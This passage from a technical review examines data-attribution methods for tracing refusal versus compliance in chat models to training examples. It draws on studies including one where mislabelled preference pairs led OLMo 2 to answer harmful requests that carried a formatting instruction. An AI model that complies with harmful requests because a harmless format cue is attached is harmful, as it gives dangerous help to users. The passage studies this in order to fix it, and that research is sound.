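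The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8. This result is useful for choosing data, although training on less data may account for part of the lower evil score.

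### Measuring a single component

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues trace individual components of a model to training data, for example induction heads to repetitive text. Unlike an ordinary influence function, their formula measures how well the component does its job instead of how well the model predicts a test text, and it uses only the gradients and curvature of the component's own parameters. For an induction head, they give the model repeated blocks of random tokens and measure how much the head raises the score of the correct next token. Because the tokens are random, the head can't score well by relying on memorized phrases.

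The researchers duplicated high-scoring text as well as deleting it, and duplication made the induction heads form sooner. Text chosen for its influence on one head also affected the others, so the scores seem to identify data that matter for the mechanism in general. But the heads kept strengthening even when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of examples while the heads were forming.

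The formula counts only the direct effect of training on the chosen component. If training on a refusal changed an earlier component that supplies the target with information, the score would leave out that effect. Chen and colleagues confirmed their scores by retraining models, but only models with up to 160 million parameters. For OLMo 2 7B, they inspected the top-ranked text without retraining. The larger obstacle for the burglary case is that the method requires a component whose function is known, and there may be no single component that determines whether the model refuses or follows instructions.

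### Fitting a rule for refusal

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) replace the component with a simple rule fitted to the model's behaviour. Their method, SMDA, estimates how each training example would change the rule. They applied it to whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with about 3 billion parameters, refuses or complies with a request.

They first looked for a layer that controls refusal. At layer 10, subtracting a refusal direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful prompts, and adding the direction made it refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on this layer, then kept the 75 features whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.

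The rule predicts the log-probability that the model's response begins with "I can't", which is how about 88% of its refusals begin. The prediction is a weighted sum of the 75 feature activations, with weights from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights:

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

*X* has one row of feature activations for each prompt, *Y* lists the measured log-probabilities, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If the rule's prediction is above a cut-off, it counts as a refusal. The table compares the rule's accuracy on new prompts with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

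| Prompts | Rule | Majority guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, in their natural proportions | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful, half refused and half answered | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

The rule partly predicts which harmful requests the model refuses. On the mixed set, it does barely better than assuming that the model always complies. Habibi and colleagues accept that the rule doesn't fully explain the model's decision, and that their method can't detect training effects outside the 75 features.

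The individual weights are also hard to interpret. The largest, +5.12 in the rule for harmful prompts, belongs to a vague feature for general informational requests. This weight predicts refusal, although the model refuses less often when the feature is active. Habibi and colleagues think it offsets the other weights in the regression. Several features for harmful content have negative weights, which predict compliance. Some of these, such as those for stereotypes about protected groups, are negative because the model often complies with such requests. The researchers showed by intervention that the refusal direction affects behaviour, but they didn't test the 75 features in the same way.

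The rule has no obvious way to account for a word limit, because the researchers chose features that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent a word limit that matters only when the request is harmful.

### How a training pair would change the rule

Habibi and colleagues scored 200 fine-tuning pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a response. Half were refusals of harmful requests and half were answers to harmless ones. For each pair, they started from the original chat model, took one training step on that pair alone, and recorded the changes in feature activations (Δ*X*) and refusal log-probabilities (Δ*Y*) across the evaluation prompts. The change in the rule's weights is approximately

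Δ*W* ≈ *U*⁻¹[Δ*X*ᵀ*Y* − (Δ*X*ᵀ*X* + *X*ᵀΔ*X*)*W* + *X*ᵀΔ*Y*], where *U* = *X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*

The terms with Δ*X* give the effect of changed features, and the last term gives the effect of changed refusal probabilities. Suppose there is one feature, two prompts and no penalty. The feature's activations are 1 and 2, and the refusal log-probabilities are −2 and −4, so the weight is −2. If a training step raises the second log-probability by 0.5, the weight rises by 0.2. If it instead raises the second activation by 0.1, the weight rises by about 0.08, even though the model is no more likely to refuse either prompt. Separating the two effects helps because the rule can change without a change in behaviour.

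For a feature representing requests to describe religious and ethnic groups, all 200 pairs shifted the weight towards refusal, but the harmful pairs shifted it more. This was because the harmful pairs changed the refusal probability more, while both kinds of pair changed the feature's activations by about the same amount. Single pairs also had scattered effects. For example, training on a refusal to write about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violence and refusal, as expected, but also shifted the weights of features for ethnic groups and copyright.

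Habibi and colleagues computed these scores by taking the pairs from public datasets and simulating how one more training step on each would change the finished model. The scores can help a developer choose new data, but they can't identify which past examples led to the burglary refusal. Simulating a single step also can't show how effects build up or cancel over many steps.

The total score of a pair is Δ*W* · *W*, which is positive when the pair pushes the weights further in the direction they already have. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a stronger push towards refusal. For example, the feature for religious and ethnic groups has a weight of −3.14 in the rule for harmful prompts. A pair that raises this weight to −2.94 makes the rule favour refusal more, but the change contributes about −0.63 to the pair's score. Habibi and colleagues nevertheless treated a higher score as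 a push towards refusal when they used the scores to filter training data.

They also report that dividing the scores by gradient size, to stop large gradients from dominating, reversed the expected order of the harmful and harmless pairs. The new scores had a correlation of −0.80 with the original ones. They kept the original scores partly because of this reversal, so those scores' agreement with the expected order is not independent evidence that they are correct. The order also depended on the evaluation prompts. The kind of pair that scored higher on average changed from one sample of 2,000 harmful prompts to another.

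### Retraining without the flagged pairs

As a practical test, Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all 200 pairs and then on two filtered sets. For the first filtered set, an automatic filter removed 86 pairs whose scores seemed to conflict with their labels. For the second, two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusals with unexpected scores and removed 34 that didn't push any relevant feature in the right direction.

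They had a language model judge the start of each model's responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They also calculated a score over 5,000 prompts. The score is higher when "I can't" has a high probability on harmful prompts and a low one on harmless prompts. The refusal counts in the table were calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Judged accuracy | Probability score |
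| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with no further training | 74 | 4 | 85.0% | 0.812 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% | 0.843 |
| Automatic filter, 114 pairs | 96 | 36 | 80.0% | 0.842 |
| Human review, 166 pairs | 96 | 28 | 84.0% | 0.867 |

Human review raised judged accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over training on all the pairs, or nine responses out of 200. The original model missed more harmful prompts but was still slightly more accurate, because it refused far fewer harmless ones. The model trained on the human-reviewed set had the best probability score, and the original model had the worst. Filtering automatically by the scores, without human judgement, made almost no difference on either measure.

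It isn't clear that attribution produced the gain from human review. All 34 pairs removed were refusals, which left 66 refusals and 100 harmless answers. Training on fewer refusals would probably make the model refuse fewer harmless requests, whichever refusals were removed. Habibi and colleagues did not compare their filter with removing 34 refusals at random, which would show whether the choice of refusals mattered. They also used only one random seed, and the evaluation included some of the prompts they used to select pairs.

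## Comparing two conflicting behaviours on one input

The model could respond to the burglary request by refusing or by writing the guide. A direction or rule for refusal describes only the first behaviour, so explaining why the model refused requires a measured quantity that covers both.

### The response contrast

For a request *x*, the response contrast is

*C* = log *p*(refusal | *x*) − log *p*(guide | *x*)

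The difference between the two natural log-probabilities is positive when this particular refusal is more probable than this particular guide. A rise of 1 in this difference multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

Gradient methods handle the difference easily. The gradient of *C* is the gradient of the refusal's log-probability minus the gradient of the guide's, and everything else in the influence formula stays the same. So for any training example *z*,

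influence of *z* on *C* = influence of *z* on log *p*(refusal) − influence of *z* on log *p*(guide)

The same is true of TracIn, MAGIC and exact retraining. Suppose that extra weight on an article about door locks raises the log-probabilities of both the refusal and the guide at a rate of 0.4. The article's influence on the refusal alone is 0.4, but its influence on the contrast is zero. If extra weight on the forged-prescription refusal raises the refusal's log-probability at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the guide's at a rate of 0.2, its influence on the contrast is 0.5.

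The idea comes from *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022), which looks for the faulty training examples behind errors in generated text, such as a news summary that names someone the article never mentions. The method subtracts each training example's influence on the corrected output from its influence on the wrong one. The subtraction is needed because free text allows many outputs, so an example can make the wrong one more likely without making the corrected one any less likely. With only two possible outputs, it would be unnecessary, because making one more likely makes the other less likely. In the paper's experiments, the contrast was critical.

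Ladhak and colleagues also avoided computing a gradient for every training example. They trained one copy of the original model for a few steps on the corrected outputs and another for a few steps on the wrong outputs. A training example is suspect if its loss is higher in the first copy than in the second. For the burglary request, one would briefly train one copy on the refusal and another on the guide, then check which copy has the lower loss on each training example.

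### Choosing the two responses

The contrast depends on which two responses one compares. Ladhak and colleagues used the human correction closest to the model's error, so the two texts differed in little but the error. Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in a point of grammar, such as "There are few cars" and the ungrammatical "There are all cars". A refusal and a burglary guide cannot be matched this closely, so the contrast between them also includes differences in vocabulary, tone and length.

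A difference in length alone can produce a large contrast. If every token has a probability of 0.7, a refusal of 10 tokens has a log-probability of −3.6 and a guide of 65 tokens has one of −23.2, so the contrast is +19.6. This doesn't mean that the model usually refuses, because there may be thousands of ways to write the guide that are each improbable but likely when taken together.

A better measure of the behaviour would be the log of the total probability of all refusals minus the log of the total probability of all compliant answers. Nobody can list all these answers, but one can estimate a training example's influence on this difference from samples, because the gradient of the log of a group's total probability is the average of the log-probability gradients of its responses, weighted by how often the model produces each one. For example, one can sample 200 answers to the burglary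 request, sort them into refusals and guides, average the training example's influence within each group, and subtract the average for guides from the average for refusals. The average for the rarer behaviour will be noisy, since a model that refuses nine times in ten will produce only about 20 guides in 200 samples.

Comparing short openings, such as the "I can't" that Habibi and colleagues measured and a compliant "Here are", takes less work because nobody has to write a guide. It also removes most of the effect of length. But an example that teaches the model to say "I'm sorry" instead of "I can't" would appear to oppose refusal, so it is safer to add up the probabilities of several openings on each side. The opening also doesn't determine how the answer continues, since a response that starts with "I can't recommend this, but" may go on to give a complete guide.

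Many answers fall between the two behaviours. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six chat models requests that conflicted mildly with their trained values and needed six labels for the responses: full compliance, compliance with a disavowal, partial compliance, refusal with an alternative, flat refusal, and a request for clarification. Another set of 100 prompts told the models to keep such concerns out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did the task while objecting to the instruction on 17 of these and rejected the framing on 8, while GPT-5 objected but did the task on 5 and rejected the framing on 16. A contrast between a flat refusal and a full guide does not measure any of the responses in between. If a training example makes the model more likely to ask why the user wants to get in, and lowers the probability of the refusal and the guide equally, its influence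 on the contrast is zero even though the user may see a different answer.

### A model with two cues

Even with a well-chosen contrast, the scores can mislead about which behaviour prevailed and why. A model small enough to solve by hand illustrates this. Its only inputs are two features of a request, a harm cue and a format cue, and it either refuses or complies. The training data are 30 refusals of requests with only the harm cue and 10 compliances with requests that have only the format cue, so no training example has both.

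Let *a* be the strength with which the harm cue favours refusal and *b* the strength with which the format cue favours compliance. On an input with both cues, the model's logit (the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying) is *a* − *b*, so here the logit is exactly the response contrast. The model has no intercept, meaning that it favours neither response when both cues are absent. Training minimises

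30 log(1 + e^(−*a*)) + 10 log(1 + e^(−*b*)) + ½(*a*² + *b*²)

The last term penalises large weights. Setting the derivatives to zero gives 30/(1 + e^*a*) = *a* and 10/(1 + e^*b*) = *b*, so *a* = 2.43 and *b* = 1.63. With both cues present, the contrast is 2.43 − 1.63 = +0.80, and the model refuses with 69% probability.

The influence function estimates the effect of removing one example by dividing its gradient by the curvature. The gradient's size is the probability the model assigns to the wrong response on that example. The curvature for the harm cue is 30 × 0.081 × 0.919, plus 1 from the penalty.

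| | Refusals (30) | Compliances (10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the wrong response | 0.081 | 0.163 |
| Curvature | 3.23 | 2.37 |
| Estimated effect of removing one | −0.025 | +0.069 |
| Actual effect of removing one | −0.025 | +0.072 |
| Sum of the estimates | −0.75 | +0.69 |
| Actual effect of removing all | −2.43 | +1.63 |

The estimated effects of single examples are accurate, but the ten largest, ignoring sign, all belong to examples of compliance, even though the model refused. Retraining without each example in turn would produce the same ranking, so a better approximation wouldn't help. Each example of refusal has a smaller effect because there are more of them. The model already fits them well, which makes their gradients small, and removing one leaves 29 others.

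The ranking correctly identifies which examples change the contrast most when removed. Removing ten compliances moves it by 1.63, while removing ten refusals moves it by 0.30. But someone who reads the top ten as the reason for the response would conclude that the model followed the format cue, when it actually refused.

Listing only the examples that support refusal doesn't solve the problem, because all 30 refusals would come first whether the model refused or complied. The sign of an example's score shows which behaviour the example supports, regardless of which behaviour the model produces.

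Adding up the scores correctly predicts that removing the refusals would lower the contrast, but underestimates the drop. The refusals' scores total 0.75, slightly less than the contrast of 0.80, so the sum predicts that a model trained on no refusals would still lean very slightly towards refusing. In fact, the contrast would fall to −1.63, and the model would comply 84% of the time. The sum is too small because it uses the effect of the first removal for all 30. Each removal has a larger effect than the one before, and the last lowers the contrast by 0.40, about 16 times as much as the first.

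More redundancy widens the gap. With 1,000 identical refusals instead of 30, each would score about 0.0008 and they would add up to 0.84, but removing them all would move the contrast by 5.2. Real refusals vary more, so the two-cue model probably exaggerates the gap.

### What research on groups has found

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well summed scores predict the effect of removing a whole group. On each of five datasets, they trained a logistic regression and built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They made most of the groups coherent, for example by choosing examples with similar features, because removing such a group should change the model most. The sums usually understated the actual effects, often by a lot, but ranked the groups almost correctly (rank correlations of 0.89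 to 0.99).

The two-cue model fits this pattern. The sums, 0.75 for the refusals and 0.69 for the compliances, are both too small, but they correctly rank the refusals first. Koh and colleagues also derived a correction for removing identical copies of one example, which divides the sum by the share of the curvature that would be left without them. For the refusals this share is 1/3.23, or 0.31, so the corrected sum is 2.43. For the compliances it is 0.42, so the corrected sum is 1.63. The correction is exact here because only the penalty would remain.

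The two corrections differ, so sums can rank groups in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues built artificial data where the sum and a more accurate estimate had opposite signs for some groups, and other data where groups with low sums had large effects. They could not explain why sums worked so much better on real data, and they left open whether this pattern holds for neural networks.

Later results on networks are less encouraging. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed groups of similar examples from six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. The rank correlation between summed scores and the results of retraining was high on handwritten digits but close to zero in the harder cases. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as ordinary influence functions. They chose difficult groups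 on purpose, but the refusals in a chat model's training data are also a group of similar examples.

Redundancy also makes lists of top-ranked examples less useful. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for school mathematics on 5% of a pool of instruction data. The model reached 19% accuracy when they chose the examples with the highest individual scores, 47% when they chose at random, and 53% when they used their own method, which penalises overlap with examples already chosen.

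That method adds a term for every pair of examples in a group, based on how the measured quantity curves as the parameters change. It raised the rank correlation with retraining in all six tests, by up to 0.67. In the two-cue model, however, the term is zero because the contrast is linear in the weights and so has no curvature. When the measured quantity is the loss on the refusal instead, the term raises the predicted effect of removing all 30 refusals from 0.23 to 0.29, but the actual effect is 1.44.

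*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects each score for the curvature lost when that one example is removed. In the paper's tests on logistic regression, which removed up to 5% of the data, this eliminated most of the underestimation. The method still adds up separate effects, though, and its accuracy guarantee assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated directions. In the two-cue model, it raises the refusals' total only from 0.75 to 0.77.

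Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied the search for the set of a given size whose removal changes the model most. They prove that the examples with the largest individual effects need not form that set, even in linear regression with exact individual effects. Removing several similar examples can do much more than their separate effects suggest, which they call amplification. For *c* identical copies, the group effect is the effect of removing one multiplied by

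*c*(1 − *h*)/(1 − *ch*)

where *h* measures how strongly a single copy determines the model's prediction on it. The formula is for linear regression, but it also works well for the two-cue model. There *h* is about 0.023, so the multiplier for the 30 refusals is about 95. In cancellation, by contrast, removing two examples that each have a positive effect changes the measured quantity less than removing only one of them.

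Hu and colleagues recommend removing the most influential example, refitting the model, scoring the remaining examples again and repeating. In their experiments, including one with a small neural network, this found sets with greater influence than a single ranking did. In the two-cue model, it would track how the remaining refusals become more important as others are removed. The method can still fail when a cluster of similar examples matters only as a group, because it starts with the example that has the largest individual effect and never reverses that choice. It also requires refitting the model after every removal, which is impractical for thousands of preference pairs.

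### Why normalised scores should not be added

Sindlinger and colleagues divide gradients by their length, which turns the influence score into a cosine, a measure of how closely two directions align. Cosines can be useful for ranking, but their sum does not estimate a group effect.

In the two-cue model without the curvature correction, every refusal has a cosine of +0.71 with the contrast and every compliance has one of −0.71. The totals are +21.2 for the 30 refusals and −7.1 for the 10 compliances. Dividing by length removes the information about how much each example moves the model, so the sizes of these totals reflect only the number of examples. Their ratio is 3 to 1, while the ratio of the true group effects is about 1.5 to 1. Counting examples was also a poor guide in a real language dataset that Koh and colleagues studied, where the number of examples a crowdworker had written did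 not predict that worker's influence on the model.

Normalising also interferes with the response contrast. Suppose the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is (6, 8) and that of the guide's is (6, 0). A training example that pushes the parameters in direction (1, 0) raises both log-probabilities equally, so its influence on the contrast is zero. But its cosine is 0.6 with the refusal's gradient and 1 with the guide's. Subtracting the cosines gives −0.4, which wrongly implies that the example raises the guide's log-probability more. One should therefore subtract the raw gradients or scores first and normalise afterwards, if at all. Even then, normalising can change how the examples rank, as it did for Habibi and colleagues.

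### Retraining with and without each set

To measure what the refusals and the instruction-following examples each contributed, one can train models under four conditions: with both sets, without the refusals, without the instruction-following examples, and without either. One then gives each model the burglary request and records the response contrast and the share of sampled answers that are refusals.

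The condition without either set makes it possible to calculate the interaction, which is how much the effect of one set depends on the presence of the other. With *f* for the average contrast in each condition,

interaction = *f*(both) − *f*(refusals only) − *f*(instructions only) + *f*(neither)

The table gives the contrasts for the two-cue model, whose compliances play the part of the instruction-following examples, and for two invented cases.

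| Training data | Two-cue model | Both sets needed | Either set enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sets | +0.80 | +2 | +2 |
| Refusals only | +2.43 | −1 | +2 |
| Instructions only | −1.63 | −1 | +2 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Interaction | 0 | +3 | −3 |

In the two-cue model, the refusals add 2.43 to the contrast and the compliances subtract 1.63, whether or not the other set is present. The two sets don't interact, even though the examples within each set are highly redundant, so it makes sense here to say that the refusals outweighed the compliances.

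No such statement is possible when the model needs both sets. Removing either one turns a refusal into a guide, so each seems responsible for the whole change of 3. This could happen if the instruction-following examples taught the model to interpret requests and the refusals taught it which ones to decline. If either set is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. This might happen if the instruction-following set also contained many cautious answers.

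The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that some attribution methods use, can still divide the credit between the sets. It averages each set's effect over the possible orders of adding them, which gives 1.5 to each when the model needs both. This division is fair in a certain sense, but an investigator who wants to know the effect of removing the refusals still needs the figure of 3.

The interaction also depends on the scale. The contrasts in the two-cue model convert to refusal probabilities of 69%, 92%, 16% and 50%, which makes the interaction about +11 percentage points instead of zero. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so the same increase in the contrast raises the probability less when the model already refuses most of the time. It is best to choose the scale before running the experiment and to report the interaction on both scales.

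### Seeds, controls and leaks

Each condition needs several training runs to average out chance. Hu and colleagues trained five networks for each set they tested and averaged the results. The interaction combines four averages, so random variation affects it more than any one of them. If the contrast has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, five independent runs per condition give a standard error of about 0.22 for each average and 0.45 for the interaction. An interaction of 0.5 would then be hard to distinguish from zero. Using the same seeds in every condition may reduce this error if models that share a seed vary together.

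Shrinking the training set may change the model no matter which examples are removed. To control for this, one can train more models with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed. As with a datamodel, the averages describe how such models tend to behave, rather than what one particular model did.

Researchers have used parts of this design. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all their data and another without the examples that had a certain property, to confirm that the model had learned the property from those examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, checked its influence scores against 270 models trained with different groups of data removed. The models had only 67 million parameters, which made so many training runs practical.

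The study warns that the filters used to find examples for removal are imperfect. This is serious because the examples are redundant, so the few that a filter misses can preserve much of the effect. If a filter misses three of the 30 refusals in the two-cue model, the remaining 10% keep the harm cue at a weight of 0.88, which is 36% of its original strength. A search for "I can't" would miss a refusal that begins "That isn't something I'd help with", and the retrained model might then seem to refuse without having seen any refusals. A stricter filter would catch more refusals, but it would also remove harmless examples whose absence could change the result.

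### Examples that belong to neither set

With no training data, the two-cue model's contrast is zero. A chat model trained without the refusal set or the instruction-following set still has its pretraining and the rest of its fine-tuning data. Crime novels, advice columns and polite customer-service replies in that data may all have shifted the contrast. If the contrast were already +3 without either set, and +2.5 with both, it would be misleading to say that the refusal examples caused the refusal.

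Some of the most important examples may combine the two cues. Adding a single example to the two-cue training data in which the model complies with a request that has both cues lowers the contrast from +0.80 to +0.36, a much larger change than any other single example could cause. The mislabelled pairs that Xiao and Aranguri found could have had a similar effect. Sorting the data into only refusals and instruction-following examples could put such pairs in the wrong set or leave them out.

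An investigator should therefore score all the training data first, look at the high-scoring examples outside the two sets, and add them as a third set if necessary. Adding a third set doubles the conditions from four to eight. Removing it only from the models trained on everything else requires fewer conditions, but leaves its interactions with the other sets unknown.

### What "governed" could mean

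The claim that refusal training governed the response can mean several things, and each needs a different test. The two-cue model passes most of these tests.

| Meaning | Test | Two-cue model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The refusals moved the contrast further than the compliances did | Compare the two group effects | Yes, 2.43 against 1.63 |
| The response depended on the refusals | Train without them | Yes, the contrast falls to −1.63 |
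| The refusals were enough without the compliances | Train without the compliances | Yes, the contrast is +2.43 |
| Refusing takes priority over following the format | Strengthen the format cue | No, doubling it gives −0.84 |

These answers can differ. If the model needs both sets of examples to produce the response, the response depends on the refusals, but the refusals alone are not enough. If either set is enough, the refusals can produce the response alone, but the response does not depend on them.

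A claim that one behaviour has priority over another is about a class of inputs. The two-cue model refuses when the cues have equal strength, but it has no rule that harm comes first. It adds two weights, and a format cue twice as strong would make it comply. A model with such a rule would refuse both the original request and the one with the stronger format cue. No attribution score for the original request can reliably distinguish these models, so one has to vary the request as well as the training data. For the burglary case, this could mean adding more formatting instructions, or making the harm less obvious, and recording when the response changes.

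"Governed" can also refer to the process inside the model that determined the response. In Llama 3.3 70B, Jalal-Kamali trained a linear probe on activations from before the model began to answer, and it predicted which of two kinds of response would follow with 87% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raised one kind of response from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut that response's natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the direction helps control the behaviour. One could connect such a direction to the training data by looking for it in the models trained without refusals. If it were absent there but present and active in the models trained on both sets, the retraining and the internal evidence would support the same explanation.

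## Retraining tests on models with conflicting behaviours

The closest real counterpart to the burglary case is OLMo 2 7B, which sometimes complied with harmful requests that carried a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit or a request to answer in formal English. The instruction did not have to relate to the harmful part of the request, and the model still refused the same requests without it. The behaviour appeared only after preference training. The data for that stage is public, so Xiao and Aranguri could check attribution scores by changing the data and repeating the training. The 32-billion-parameter version had the same problem more severely, complying with about 25% of harmful requests that carried such an instruction.

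### Comparing a response with a preference pair

Xiao and Aranguri compare activations instead of gradients. They start with a prompt that the model refused before preference training but answered harmfully afterwards. They feed the prompt and each response through the earlier model, average one layer's activations over the tokens of each response, and subtract:

behaviour vector = average activations on the new response − average activations on the old response

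Each preference pair gets a vector in the same way:

pair vector = average activations on the accepted response − average activations on the rejected response

The pair's score is the cosine between the two vectors. A high score means the pair pushes the model in roughly the direction its behaviour changed.

Suppose the activations are two numbers. The first rises with harmful compliance and the second with keeping to a word limit, and the behaviour vector is (2, 0). A pair that prefers a harmful answer to a refusal might have the vector (1, 0.5) and score 0.89. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses reverses the vector, so the same pair with the correct label would score −0.89. If both answers in a pair are harmless and only the accepted one keeps to the limit, the pair might have the vector (0, 1) and score zero.

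To trace the behaviour in general, the researchers averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts. They selected these from 8,000 candidates written by another language model, keeping those that produced harmful responses only after preference training and only with a formatting instruction. To check the average vector, they added it to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with 29% of harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, up from zero, but the vector had little effect on plain harmful requests. It therefore seems to represent this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

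They also used these scores to discover the behaviour. They scored random user prompts against random preference pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of scores. One group contained harmful prompts that the model had started to answer, along with pairs in which the harmful answer was preferred. Other groups showed that the model had learned to bold titles and give longer replies to greetings. In OLMo 3 7B, the same procedure pointed to harmful role-play, which rose from 39.3% to 70.0% of responses after preference training. They did not retrain that model.

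### Removing pairs and swapping their labels

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 preference pairs with the activation method and two alternatives. For one, they adapted LESS, the gradient method that accounts for the Adam optimiser, to preference pairs. For the other, a language model rated how much more toxic each accepted response was than the rejected one. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training.

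Each model generated 100 responses to each of 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction. A language model classified the responses as harmful or not, and its labels matched a human's on 90.6% of a sample of 500. The table gives the percentage of responses classified as harmful, which was 7.63% for the model trained on the original data.

| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
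| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation method | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

With 30,000 pairs, the activation method did best, reducing harmful responses by 63% through removal and 78% through swapping. With 3,000 removals, LESS and the toxicity judge both did better than the activation method. LESS got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 removals, although the larger set contains the smaller one. The extra 18,000 pairs may have included many that discouraged harmful compliance. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy for examples that are less similar to the target.

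Some of these differences could be due to chance. The published intervals, such as 2.86% ± 0.23, cover variation across test prompts but not across training seeds. The random removals give a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. Removing a few thousand random pairs should barely matter, yet the three results range from 6.67% to 8.18%. The gap between the activation method and random removal at 30,000 pairs is much larger than that range, so the selected pairs very probably contributed to the behaviour. The gap between the activation method and the toxicity judge is only 0.75 percentage points, which is too small to show that one is better.

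The swapping results are harder to interpret. If a pair has the wrong label, swapping it removes a bad example and adds a good one, so swapping should work at least as well as removal. But with the activation method, swapping 12,000 pairs left 6.33% of responses harmful, compared with 3.30% after removal. Xiao and Aranguri think swapping needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the noise, but ruling out chance would require training several models per condition. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced the rate to 4.96%, so part of the 78% reduction may come from disrupting preference training in general. When each method is compared with random changes of the same kind, swapping did not clearly do better than removal.

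They also used three benchmarks to check whether the changes damaged the model in other ways. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and XSTest here measures how often the model refuses safe prompts.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
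| Original preference data | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| 30,000 removed, activation method | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| 30,000 swapped, activation method | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |
| 30,000 swapped at random | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |

Removal did little harm, apart from a small rise in refusals of safe prompts that may be noise. Swapping lowered the mathematics score, but random swapping did too, so the choice of pairs probably did not cause the drop. Neither removal nor swapping lowered the instruction-following score, so the model could stop complying with most harmful requests without becoming worse at following ordinary instructions.

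### What the mislabelled pairs explain

In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. To build the pairs, the developers collected responses from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, accepted the one with the highest grade and chose the rejected one at random from the rest. GPT-4o evidently sometimes gave a harmful answer a higher grade than a refusal.

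The preference data contained direct examples of harmful compliance, and removing many of them made the behaviour less common, so it would be wrong to describe the result as instruction-following data overriding refusal data. Some of these examples also combined both cues. In one published pair, the user asks for an insult in an old-fashioned style, and the accepted response provides it. In the two-cue model, a single example of this kind had a large effect.

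Ordinary formatting examples may still have contributed, since nobody retrained the model without the harmless pairs that reward keeping to a format. The activation method may also be poor at finding such pairs. Its behaviour vector compares a harmful answer with a refusal, but both responses in a formatting pair usually comply, so the difference between them may have little to do with refusing. The absence of formatting pairs from the top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence that they didn't matter.

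The mislabelled pairs alone also don't explain why the model kept refusing plain harmful requests. The grader may have preferred harmful answers mainly when a request contained detailed instructions, or the formatting pairs may have taught the model to comply whenever a request included a formatting instruction. Retraining under the four conditions described earlier, with and without each set, could distinguish between these explanations if the mislabelled pairs were treated as a third set.

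For another of the rankings, Xiao and Aranguri asked a judge to rate responses for being both toxic and faithful to the user's instructions. They conclude that adding instruction-following made the rating less useful, but the combined rating did better than toxicity alone in three of the six conditions and worse in the other three.

All these results show that the selected pairs raised the rate of harmful answers across 120 prompts, but not which pairs produced any one answer. Ranking pairs by their closest match to any of the 150 behaviour vectors for individual prompts worked less well than using the averaged vector. Removing the top 30,000 pairs in this ranking left 4.52% of responses harmful, compared with 2.86% for the averaged vector. Averaging probably cancels features specific to a single prompt, such as its topic, but this comparison also lacks repeated training runs.

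### Removing the models that supplied the responses

The accepted responses came from 20 models, so Xiao and Aranguri could also check which models supplied the harmful ones. If the top 3,000 pairs were spread evenly, they would include about 0.8% of each model's accepted responses. The activation method placed 1.87% of InternLM-2.5-20B's accepted responses in the top 3,000, the largest share of any model.

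For each ranking, they removed every pair with a response from any of the four most over-represented models, then retrained. Harmful responses fell to 2.33% with the averaged activation vector, 3.28% with LESS and 3.03% with the toxicity judge. The ranking based on individual prompts had worked less well for removing single pairs, but here it did best, at 1.17%, with no loss on GSM8K.

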